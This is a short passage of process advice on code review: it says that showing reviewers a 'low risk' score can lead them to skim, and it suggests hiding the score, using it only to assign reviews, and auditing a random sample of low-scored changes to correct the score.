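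A risk score can itself cause over-reliance, because a reviewer who sees "low risk" has another reason to skim. A team could hide the score from reviewers and use it only to decide who reviews what. It could also give a random sample of changes scored low-risk a careful human-first review. If reviewers found serious bugs in that sample, the team could correct the score before relying on it for more code.
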